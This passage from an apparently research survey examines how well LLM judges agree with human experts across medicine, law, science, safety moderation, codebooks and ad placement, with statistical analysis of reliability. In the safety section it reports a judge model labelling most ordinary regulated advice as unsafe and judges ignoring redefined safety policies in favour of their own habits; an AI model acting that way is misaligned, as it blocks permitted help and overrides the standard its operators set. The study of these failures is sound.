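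- In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of LLM judges correlated with the original expert panels at 0.68 on the quality of diagnoses, while a second human panel correlated with them at 0.40. The second panel rescored only 30 cases, so its figure is imprecise.

In law, two studies seem to contradict each other. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had legal and financial professionals write 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for each question. The LLM judges only had to decide whether an answer met each criterion. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.60, about the same as two experts agreed with each other (0.59). Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54.

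Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. Three senior law students rated, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had analyzed free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same analyses, and their scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The LLM judges agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 among the students. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

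The students' ratings can't support that conclusion on their own. Most of them were 4s and 5s, which left little variation to predict. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and a judge's expected correlation with that average is at most about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation was about 70% of that maximum. The judges and the students also ranked the three prompts behind the analyses in the same order. A panel of practising lawyers, using a scale that better separated good analyses from weak ones, might have shown either good agreement or a real failure.

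The results in science are better, but the studies are small. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), LLM judges agreed with the combined labels of five experts at kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. GPT-5.5's higher agreement rate doesn't show better judgment, because always picking the majority's choice would have matched individual experts 72% to 78% of the time.

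### Which expert?

There may be no single expert standard where experts differ as much as they did on MultiPref. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model imitate nine experts individually. The experts, who worked in language technology or the IT industry, had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. Without information about the expert, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same score as the expert between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Fine-tuning on a few of each expert's scores raised that range to between 22% and 46%.

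Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to explain their criteria. Using a method that edits a small part of the model's weights, they gave the model each expert's professional background, either with or without the stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. The experts may not have known exactly how they scored, or may have rationalized their scores when they filled in the questionnaire later. But the model was small and old and may have been unable to use the criteria, so this is better evidence that experts differ than that their explanations are useless.

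An individual expert's standard may also change over time. When Lin and colleagues had experts score some proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the rest changed by just one point. That percentage could represent as few as three out of eight scores, so the exact rate isn't reliable.

Some disagreement among experts comes from the rating procedure. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts' agreement on correctness rose by 11% when software first divided each answer into separate points. The SummEval experts agreed much more after seeing one another's scores. Because of the reliability ceiling, these choices also affect a judge's measured performance.

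### An expert standard or a written one?

LLM judges may agree with the experts on SummEval because they learned during training what experts value in a summary. Or they may apply whatever standard the prompt gives, and the SummEval definitions were written by people much like the experts. Both panels received the same instructions, but the experts, who were summarization researchers, were more likely to read terms such as "coherence" as intended.

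Fluency helps to separate these explanations because the experts' ratings depart from the written definition. The definition that Haldar and colleagues quoted in their prompt rules out capitalization errors, and the SummEval summaries are entirely in lower case. The experts evidently didn't mind, since their median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma matched the experts' scores on only 13% of the summaries and Qwen on 25%, usually because they scored lower. The judges probably applied the definition more literally than the experts did. Yet simple classifiers, trained on expert ratings, could predict the experts' fluency scores from the judges' internal activity with alphas of 0.56 and 0.60. The models' internal activity therefore contained the relevant information about the summaries, but their scores weighted it differently from the experts' scores.

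Legal decisions also fit the second explanation. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated with LLMs an earlier experiment in which professional judges were influenced less by precedent, and more by sympathy for a defendant, than law students were. The LLMs decided more like the students. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that most models answered questions about contracts more like lay people than like legal professionals. This evidence is indirect because the models were answering legal questions rather than scoring texts.

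If judges mainly follow the written standard, better rubrics should bring them closer to experts. In *RubricRAG* (2026), criteria that people had written for each question helped judges tell good answers from bad ones more than general criteria did. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a criterion predicts a judge's verdict better than chance, even without the answer being judged. This is only limited support for the idea that judges mainly follow the written standard, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and even a perfect judge would reject more answers on those.

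However, a rubric doesn't help a judge apply criteria that experts leave out of it. The judges in Buckley and colleagues' study had the published medical rubrics and still missed the physicians' standard on several tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen3 32B on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task raised its agreement on the published hospital cases from 82% to 92%, and on diagnostic reasoning from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt didn't consistently improve agreement. The fine-tuned model learned how one panel applied the rubric, including any biases that panel had, so another group of physicians might disagree with it.

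The written-standard explanation therefore has more support, though none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test could have experts and crowd workers each write a rubric for the same summaries, then give the judge one rubric at a time. If the judge has learned an expert standard, its ratings should stay close to the experts' under both rubrics, but if it follows the written standard, they should move toward the crowd's when it uses the crowd's rubric.

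## Do judges agree better where an answer can be checked?

If judges mainly follow the written standard, they should agree with people most where that standard leaves the least to interpretation. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* offers the best-controlled test, because only the rubric changes while the answers, the judges and the people stay the same. The 1,182 answers come from 27 models responding to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLMs scored each answer: GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B were the LLMs. GPT-4's scores date from 2024 and the others from May 2026.

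There were three rubrics. "Task quality" asks whether the answer meets constraints that someone can verify. "Linguistic acceptability" asks whether a native speaker would find it grammatical and natural, and "hallucinations" asks whether it contains unsupported content. These are the average Pearson correlations between single raters:

| Rubric | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
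|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 66% |

People agreed with each other less on the last two rubrics, which limits how well any judge can match them, but this explains only a small part of the drop. Dividing each judge–human correlation by the square root of the human–human one estimates how well a judge tracks the opinion that people share. The result is 0.61 for task quality, 0.35 for linguistic acceptability and 0.40 for hallucinations. The same figures for a single person are 0.69, 0.60 and 0.60. Between the checkable rubric and the other two, the figure falls by about 0.09 for a person and by more than 0.20 for a judge.

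The contrast appeared in all three subject areas. Judge–human agreement was 85% to 92% of human–human agreement on task quality and 49% to 66% on the other two rubrics. Results for single languages are less certain because some languages had few answers. Judge–judge agreement exceeded judge–human agreement by amounts ranging from almost nothing in Telugu to 0.227 in Bengali.

On the two rubrics the paper treats as subjective, two LLM judges agreed with each other about as well as two people did. Agreement among the judges alone would not have shown that they were scoring something different from what people were scoring.

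Classing hallucinations as subjective is odd, though, since whether a claim has support is largely a question of fact. The judges could not check this, because they were prompted to rely on general knowledge and given no source to compare the answer with. Agreement may therefore depend on whether the judge can check an answer, and not just on whether a correct answer exists.

### Agreement as an angle

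The paper reports many of its results as angles. To get one, subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and treat the remaining numbers as an arrow, with one coordinate per answer. The cosine of the angle between two such arrows is their Pearson correlation, so:

angle = arccos |r|

Two people's scores for task quality have a correlation of 0.474, which gives an angle of 61.7°. The angle is 0° when two raters' scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 90° when their scores are uncorrelated. For a single rubric, the angle adds no information to the correlation.

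Measured against the same target, the average of two other people, the judges were on average 60.7° away on task quality and the held-out person was 56.4° away, a gap of 4.3°. The gap was larger on linguistic acceptability (11.0°) and hallucinations (9.3°). The best single judge was slightly closer to the target than the held-out person on task quality, at 55.3°, but no judge was closer on the other rubrics.

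Without the matching, the judges would have seemed to agree with people on task quality better than people agree with each other. The judges' correlation with the average of all three people was 0.52, while the correlation between two people was 0.47.

### How many ways do people disagree?

It would be useful to know which kind of rubric one has before running any judge. The paper proposes a measure that needs only the human ratings. With three raters, it is:

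d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²)

The three raters' scores vary along three independent directions (their principal components), and each λ is the amount of variation along one of them. If the raters agree perfectly, all the variation lies along one direction and d is 1. If their scores are unrelated and equally spread out, d is 3.

Splitting the three rubrics by subject area gives nine combinations. The value of d was 2.10 to 2.14 for the three task-quality combinations and 2.30 to 2.52 for the six subjective ones, so the two kinds of rubric didn't overlap. Its rank correlation with the judges' angle was 0.68 across all nine combinations but −0.03 among the six subjective ones, so d didn't predict which of those six would be worst.

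The measure also adds little to ordinary human–human agreement. If three raters have equally spread scores and each pair correlates at r, the formula reduces to:

d = 3 / (1 + 2r²)

On the task quality of health answers, r was 0.453, which gives 2.13, compared with an actual value of 2.10. The simplified formula comes within 0.05 of the actual value in all nine cases. The paper's own checks support the same conclusion, since human–human agreement predicted the judges' angle at least as well as d did (a rank correlation of −0.78), and d no longer predicted wider angles once the analysis accounted for that agreement.

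A bigger limitation is that only three rubrics had several identifiable raters, and only one of those, task quality, was checkable. The nine combinations are these three rubrics appearing three times each. Any other difference between task quality and the other two, such as its wording in the prompt, could have produced the same separation.

### Pooling and training the judges

Averaging several judges cancels their individual errors but not the errors they share. If one keeps adding similar judges, the correlation between their average and people approaches:

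one judge's correlation with people / √(correlation between two judges)

The table below shows correlations with the average of two people. The columns for one judge, five judges and one person convert the paper's angles, while the "unlimited" columns apply the formula above to judges and people:

| Rubric | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One person | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
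| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Two judges were enough to beat one person on task quality. The paper extrapolates from its pools of one to five judges and concludes that no pool, however large, would beat one person on the other rubrics. That conclusion is doubtful because the formula puts an unlimited pool just below one person on linguistic acceptability and slightly above one person on hallucinations.

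But matching one person is an easy standard for the average of many judges. Compared with an equally large pool of people, the LLMs would reach 84% of the possible correlation on task quality, 58% on linguistic acceptability and 67% on hallucinations. So the paper's main point still holds that these judges share errors that averaging can't remove, and that the errors are larger on the two subjective rubrics.

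Training helped less than one might hope on a separate set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, with rubrics for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Fourteen untrained judges, including GPT-5.5, had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings. The data don't record which of the 15 annotators gave which rating, so there is no way to tell how well a person would have done or how much of the failure comes from noisy ratings.

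Three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters were then trained on 5,683 human ratings and 2,935 human choices between answers. They learned to use the whole scale, and the spread of their scores rose from 32% to 108% of the spread in people's scores. But they learned little about which answers people would rate highly, as their average correlation with people rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

Adding examples to the prompt helped more than training did. The best result, 0.184, came from a trained version of the Indian model Sarvam-M with three human-rated examples in its prompt. The untrained Sarvam-M did just as well overall when given examples, although its scores for completeness didn't improve. These results don't show whether training works better on checkable criteria, because the paper counts none of the health data's rubrics as checkable.

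### Judging against a reference answer

An answer is easiest to check by comparing it with one already known to be correct. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues had three trained annotators and 54 LLMs check 1,994 answers from six question-answering datasets this way. Some questions were about general reading passages and others about technical or company documents. The annotators gave 1 for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a failure or a factual conflict.

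The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Of those, 27 also had kappas with the annotators at most one standard deviation below the annotators' kappas with one another. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, at 0.81.

That model dates from 2024, as does Llama 3 70B, which had the highest correlation (0.88). GPT-5's chat version had 0.81, barely higher than the small Llama 3.1 8B at 0.80. If comparing an answer with a reference took much skill, the newer and larger models should have had a clear lead.

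The setup explains part of the close agreement. The annotators studied model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before their ratings counted, so they had learned a common standard. The study also has no open-ended task for comparison, so it shows that judges can do well with a reference but not how much worse they would do without one.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cover a wider range of tasks. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, scored 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) below are for scores from 0 to 5. The first compares the students' average with the judges' average, and the other two measure how reliable each group's average is:

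| Material rated | People and judges | Students' average | Judges' average | Typical gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 10.2% |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 9.5% |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 13.0% |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 10.0% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
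| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 8.5% |

On MT-Bench, people and judges had the lowest ICC but also the smallest gap between their scores (last column). This can happen when most answers are about equally good, which lowers an ICC.

That can't be the whole explanation, because students rated the same answers and lost far less consistency than judges did when the task became open-ended. When the figures are converted to the reliability of a single rater, a judge is slightly more reliable than a student on sentence similarity (0.84 against 0.79) but much less reliable on MT-Bench (0.22 against 0.43) and SummEval (0.18 against 0.53).

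Two benchmarks don't fit a simple division into checkable and uncheckable. TruthfulQA asks factual questions that many people get wrong, yet agreement between people and judges was low. Li and colleagues suggest that items like these are hard to score without a reference or more context. Moral decisions have no answer key, but people and judges agreed closely about them, perhaps because many of the scenarios have an obvious right choice.

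The choice of scale also mattered more for some tasks than others. On sentence similarity, the ICC between people and judges stayed between 0.88 and 0.93 across the 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. On TruthfulQA, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.57. Overall, agreement was best on the 0–5 scale (0.85) and worst on the 0–10 scale (0.81). There is no obvious reason why the middle scale should be worst, and with 25 items per benchmark, the order could easily be due to chance.

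### Concrete and abstract traits

A property can be easy to observe without there being a correct answer. To find out whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and LLM judges rate five traits in chatbot replies. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. These are the ICCs for single replies:

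| Trait | People and judges | Among people | Among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (refusing, being cautious) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness (adapting, engaging) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Boldness (being original, opinionated) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgment) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

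Judges agreed most with people on traits that a reader can more or less point to in the text. Noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain the lower agreement on other traits. For guardedness, the correlation between judges and people was 0.60, close to the maximum of 0.66 that the reliability of the human ratings allows. For deference, it was 0.14, well below the maximum of 0.45.

Five traits can't establish a general rule, and Contreras calls the order descriptive. The sample was also chosen to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which tends to raise agreement. The result is still useful because the judges were fairly recent and the same replies were used for all five traits.

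When a trait is easy to observe, a judge can also rely on a shortcut, such as rating verbosity by word count. Contreras's data give only weak evidence that LLM judges did this more than people. When he averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models, the judges' verbosity scores correlated with word count at 0.87 and people's at only 0.44, which he interprets as a judge bias toward treating length as verbosity. But people's averages had a reliability of just 0.31, which limits their correlation with word count to about 0.56. Correcting for this raises people's correlation from 0.44 to about 0.79.

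### Checkable answers that judges still got wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine annotators scored 300 answers almost identically, but two small LLM judges run on the researchers' own hardware agreed poorly with them. Llama 3 8B's scores correlated with the annotators' average at 0.28, and Qwen2.5 7B's at 0.34. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, and Llama scored them an average of 23 points too high on a 100-point scale.

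| Type of question | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Both judges did best on factual questions, which fits the idea that checking helps. But mathematics is at least as checkable, and Llama's scores there were practically unrelated to people's. The judges had a detailed rubric but no answer key, so they had to solve each problem themselves before they could recognize a wrong answer. Each type had only 60 answers, and both models are old and small, so the exact numbers matter less than Llama's complete failure where people agreed easily.

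Giving judges an answer key doesn't always improve agreement. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on tasks in which an AI agent must call several software tools, some of which need the results of earlier calls. Six judges scored its 3,808 cases with and without the correct solution. Having the solution lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with a programmed reference by 1.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9.

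The paper suggests that these judges held too closely to the solution they were given. An agent can sometimes reach the same result by another route, and a judge that expects one particular sequence of calls may reject it. But the solutions helped in general. As the tasks became harder, the judges' agreement with the reference fell 1.5 times as fast without solutions as with them. On the hardest tasks without solutions, agreement was between 77% and 82% for all six judges, whatever their size.

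With the solutions available, QwQ-32B came closest to the programmed reference, but GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the human raters. So even where an answer can be checked, the check and the raters may not measure the same thing.

The human rights cases of Raina and colleagues raise a similar problem. The law students and the LLM judges could all compare GPT-5.4's analyses with the court's own assessment, yet the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the students. The students' uneven ratings explain some of this, as discussed earlier. But a long legal argument also differs from a short factual answer as a reference, because it shows what a thorough analysis contains without settling how many points a less thorough one deserves.

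The easily checked parts of those cases revealed little about quality. One question was whether each of four required steps appeared in the analysis, and both groups answered yes at least 92% of the time. Another check was whether GPT-5.4 had predicted the court's decision. Both groups gave their highest ratings to the analyses written with an expert's instructions, but GPT-5.4 predicted 17 of 22 decisions correctly with those instructions and 18 without them. Always predicting a violation would also have been right in 17 cases.

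### Clearer criteria or familiar answers?

There are two main explanations for why judges do better on checkable criteria. One is that such criteria are clearer, so people and judges are more likely to apply the same standard. The other is that developers train models heavily on questions with known answers, which makes models better at recognizing correct answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* does not determine the cause, and its main result is consistent with both explanations.

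Clearer criteria would explain why people also agreed more on task quality. They could help judges more than people, since a judge has only the written rubric, while native speakers share an unwritten sense of what sounds natural. The results with reference answers also support this explanation. Models from 2024 did as well as newer ones, which suggests that recent training on verifiable answers isn't necessary once the judge has the correct answer. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a codebook, several recent LLMs agreed better with the coders without further training.

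But clarity isn't enough when the judge has to find the answer itself. The mathematics questions that Llama 3 8B failed on were clear, and the agent tasks became harder to judge even though the criterion stayed the same. In both cases the judges probably lacked ability, which training can supply. It is hard to tell exactly how much training contributes, because Qwen2.5 7B, which did far better on mathematics, differs from Llama in many ways besides training.

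Some of the agreement could also come from training. STS-B has been public since 2017, TruthfulQA since 2021 and ToxiGen since 2022, so their items and labels may have been in the judges' training data. A fairer comparison would use rules that could not have been in any model's training data, such as an invented citation style where every case has a definite right answer. If agreement depends mainly on whether an answer can be checked, judges should agree with people about as well on the invented style as on a familiar one. If it depends more on training, they should agree less on the invented style, even though people find it just as easy to check.

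## Can a judge apply a standard that differs from its own habits?

An invented citation style would test whether a judge can apply a standard that is new to it. A standard that contradicts what the model has learned, such as an unusual definition of "safe" or "protest", is harder to apply. One hypothesis is that judges do well where a domain's standard of quality matches their training and badly where it differs.

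Ordinary agreement figures can't test this, because a judge that follows its instructions and one that follows its habits give the same verdicts wherever the two coincide. Suppose that verdicts are yes or no, that the local standard and the judge's habit differ on a share d of the items, and that the judge follows the local standard on a share f of those. If it makes no other errors:

agreement = 1 − d(1 − f)

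A judge that completely ignores a website's moderation policy (f = 0) still agrees with the moderators on 95% of comments if the policy differs from the judge's own habits on only 5% of them. On a site where the policy differs on 40% of comments, the same judge agrees with the moderators on only 60%. Agreement on the first site is therefore a poor guide to agreement on the second. Estimating f requires items on which the policy and the judge's habits conflict.

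### Changing the definition of "safe"

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts for 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models specialized in detecting unsafe content. The main test used 779 requests to chatbots in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Annotators had recorded which of five sensitive topics each request touched on and whether it went beyond neutral information, so the researchers could work out the correct label under different policies.

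The standard policy classified a request as unsafe only if it went beyond neutral information. One variant classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. A stricter variant classified even requests for neutral information on the five topics as unsafe, such as asking where to find resources on self-harm. Under these variants, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when they should have changed more than 15%. Their balanced accuracy was 67% under the standard policy but 58% and 54% under the variants, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving the standard policy out of the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the judges had barely used it.

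The judges could follow a strange policy when it didn't conflict with their habits. When only ball sports counted as unsafe, most of them correctly classified over 95% of texts about sports and other topics. But the Claude models and the small Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of the original requests, all of which were safe under this policy.

Explaining unfamiliar terms in the prompt also helped the judges on 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, raising their average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe requests a judge flags with the share of flagged requests that are unsafe.) Explaining regional terms in the multilingual requests gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges could already interpret most of them.

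Safety may be an unusually hard case because developers may have trained models to resist prompts that redefine it. The judges also had to answer without explaining their verdicts, and newer models that reason before answering might follow the policies better.

### Where judges share a safety standard

If training sets a judge's standard, judges from different developers should agree most where their training taught similar standards. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about replies from GPT-4o mini. In 300 cases, the user had asked for advice in a regulated field such as finance or for an automated decision, and in 56 the request was more overtly harmful. These are the alphas among the judges for replies in English:

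| Question about the reply | Regulated advice and decisions | Overtly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it include warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges agreed 74% of the time on whether advice was safe, but this was no better than chance. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, reasoning that an LLM shouldn't give it. Its verdicts were fairly stable when the researchers translated the replies into other languages (alpha = 0.58), so it was probably applying a stricter standard rather than answering erratically.

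This fits the hypothesis, but the study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were closer to people. Rare labels also explain some of the low alphas. For example, the judges agreed 99.8% of the time on refusals of advice, but the alpha was 0.40.

### Does the verdict change when it should?

Another way to find out what a judge responds to is to edit the text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should survive an edit that leaves the construct intact, and it should change after an edit that alters the construct. They measure each with a proportion:

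- S (invariance) is the share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- R (sensitivity) is the share of construct-altering edits after which it changes.

A judge that never changed its verdict would have an S of 1 and an R of 0.

The construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, if the original claim was that a method may improve performance in one river basin, an edit could extend the claim to all basins or delete "may". Edits meant to preserve the construct changed the formatting, tone or order of clauses. Three people checked the edits, and the researchers kept an edit only if a majority confirmed that it had the intended effect.

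Seven judges, most of them small models, gave graded scores, which the researchers turned into verdicts. They set a threshold for each judge that kept S, the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, at 0.90 or higher. With these thresholds, S averaged 0.945, but R averaged only 0.319, meaning that verdicts changed after fewer than a third of the edits that made a claim go too far. R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Verdicts changed more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases (0.383) than when it made the claim more certain (0.262), and least often when it deleted a hedge (0.210).

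These figures may understate what the judges detected, since a score can move without crossing the threshold. The study also has no matched human baseline, because the annotators compared the two sentences side by side instead of grading them. It doesn't show whether the judges missed the changes because of their habits or because the task was too hard for small models.

### Agreement from surface features

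A judge that misses such changes can still agree with people if people's labels follow surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and formatting to predict which of two answers a dataset's labels favored. They report that the classifiers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, where guessing would get 50%. The range rests on only four of them, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers rather than comparisons.

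The classifiers scored highest, 67.4%, on the human votes in MT-Bench. They scored 62.4% on RewardBench, even though its designers had tried to prevent judges from succeeding by favoring long answers. That attempt reversed the shortcut, so always picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. The classifiers came closest to chance, at 54.7%, on RM-Bench, which presents its answers in three different styles.

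This shows how much agreement is possible without understanding the answers, but that agreement transferred poorly. Kappa was only 0.16 and 0.11 in the two cases where the labels were compatible enough to try a classifier on another dataset. The results don't show that LLM judges use the same shortcuts, because the classifiers learned from each dataset's own labels. People may also genuinely prefer longer or better-formatted answers.

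### Codebooks that redefine familiar words

Social scientists often give ordinary words special definitions. For instance, one project counts rallies in support of a cause as protests, while another excludes them. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) tested whether small models follow such definitions, using codebooks for US protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. On the violence codebook, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with uninformative ones or swapped them between definitions. On the manifestos, Mistral classified a sentence about education funding as welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category.

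Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the same codebooks and attached every definition to a different category name. A model that followed the codebook would use the new names, while one that relied on what the names usually mean would tend to keep the original labels:

| Texts | Mistral 7B: new definition | Mistral 7B: original label | Llama 3.3 70B: new definition | Llama 3.3 70B: original label |
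|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 25% | 45% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 0% | 50% |

The remaining answers matched neither or were invalid. The larger model kept the original labels at least as often as the smaller one, though its figures come from only 200 texts per codebook and one rearrangement of the names.

Swapping category names is an extreme test. A person who had to write "riot" for every peaceful march would probably slip sometimes, and real codebooks usually shift a category's boundary rather than give it another category's meaning. Both models are also old. Disagreement with human labels isn't always the model's fault, either. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the codebook may leave out a distinction, or the human labels may depart from the codebook.

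When the written standard has a gap, a judge may fill it with its own priorities. Suppose a rubric asks for accuracy and brevity without saying which matters more. If one answer is more accurate and the other is shorter, the rubric doesn't determine a winner. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), six open-weight judges that answered without reasoning picked a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts, depending on the judge. They had correctly handled the control cases, in which one answer was at least as good on every criterion or the two were equal.

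### Where should an advertisement go?

Models have probably seen few human judgments about where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. For *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 students and researchers compared answers that differed mainly in whether the ad came at the start, early, late or at the end. They answered six questions, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could declare a tie.

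Eight leading judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human rater's answer only 44% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options. Overall, people liked ads with a "sponsored" label best at the end of the answer, and unlabelled ads best late in the answer but before the end. Nearly all the judges preferred the end in both cases, often far more strongly than people did. When the researchers split the preference for unlabelled ads into shares for the four positions, the end got 28% based on people's choices and 69% based on Claude's.

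The dataset has only one human answer per question and comparison, so there is no human baseline for the judges' scores of 44% to 50%. The prompt also told the judges to choose a tie when uncertain, which may have lowered their scores. But neither problem easily explains why the judges favored the end regardless of the label.

### Do better prompts, examples or training solve the problem?

Rewording the task can weaken a habit. When Alloula and colleagues renamed the labels "category 1" and "category 2" and removed the word "safety", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies. Accuracy on requests rose from 58% to 68% under the first variant, but only from 54% to 56% under the stricter one. Accuracy on chatbot replies under the stricter policy fell from 68% to 49%, so some of the extra changes were wrong.

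Written standards do have some effect. *PReMISE* (2026) found that changing the rubric changes what a fixed judge measures. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, clearer codebook instructions brought several recent LLMs closer to the coders. But that codebook made a vague standard more precise, and a model may follow a clarification more easily than a definition that contradicts what it has learned.

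Examples can have a much larger effect. When every category name was reassigned but the examples in the prompt kept their old labels, Mistral 7B's F1 under the new definitions was about 0.02. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 after Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match. But the model may have been copying labels from similar texts more than applying the definitions. With the original category names, giving each text the most common label among its retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the gain without an LLM on the two codebooks where examples helped most.

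Training has a similar limitation, because it can teach a model to reproduce past labels without making it better at following a changed codebook. It did raise Mistral's F1 in Halterman and Keith's experiments, from 0.53 to 0.82 on political violence, though only from 0.65 to 0.72 on protests. But when Mishra and colleagues trained two models on each of the three datasets and then reassigned the definitions, all six trained versions kept the original labels more often than before training, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Only one became reliably better at following the new definitions, by 2 points.

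That may be enough if the standard is stable. Training on people's choices raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B, a small model, on the advertising data from 40% to 51% for labelled ads and from 37% to 56% for unlabelled ones, both higher than any of the eight leading judges achieved. Ai and colleagues tested it on conversations it hadn't seen, but didn't use separate annotators for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning how these 12 people answer, including how often they declare a tie.

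## Do judges fail where quality depends on culture?

Cultural variability is a form of preference heterogeneity in which people largely agree within groups but disagree between them. Unlike careless errors, these differences don't cancel out in a large panel. If American raters give a snack a 1 and Chinese raters give it a 5, the average of 3 matches neither group's opinion.

A single agreement figure also hides which group a judge follows. Suppose a share w of the panel belongs to group A, and the judge matches a share a of group A's verdicts and b of group B's:

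overall agreement = w·a + (1 − w)·b

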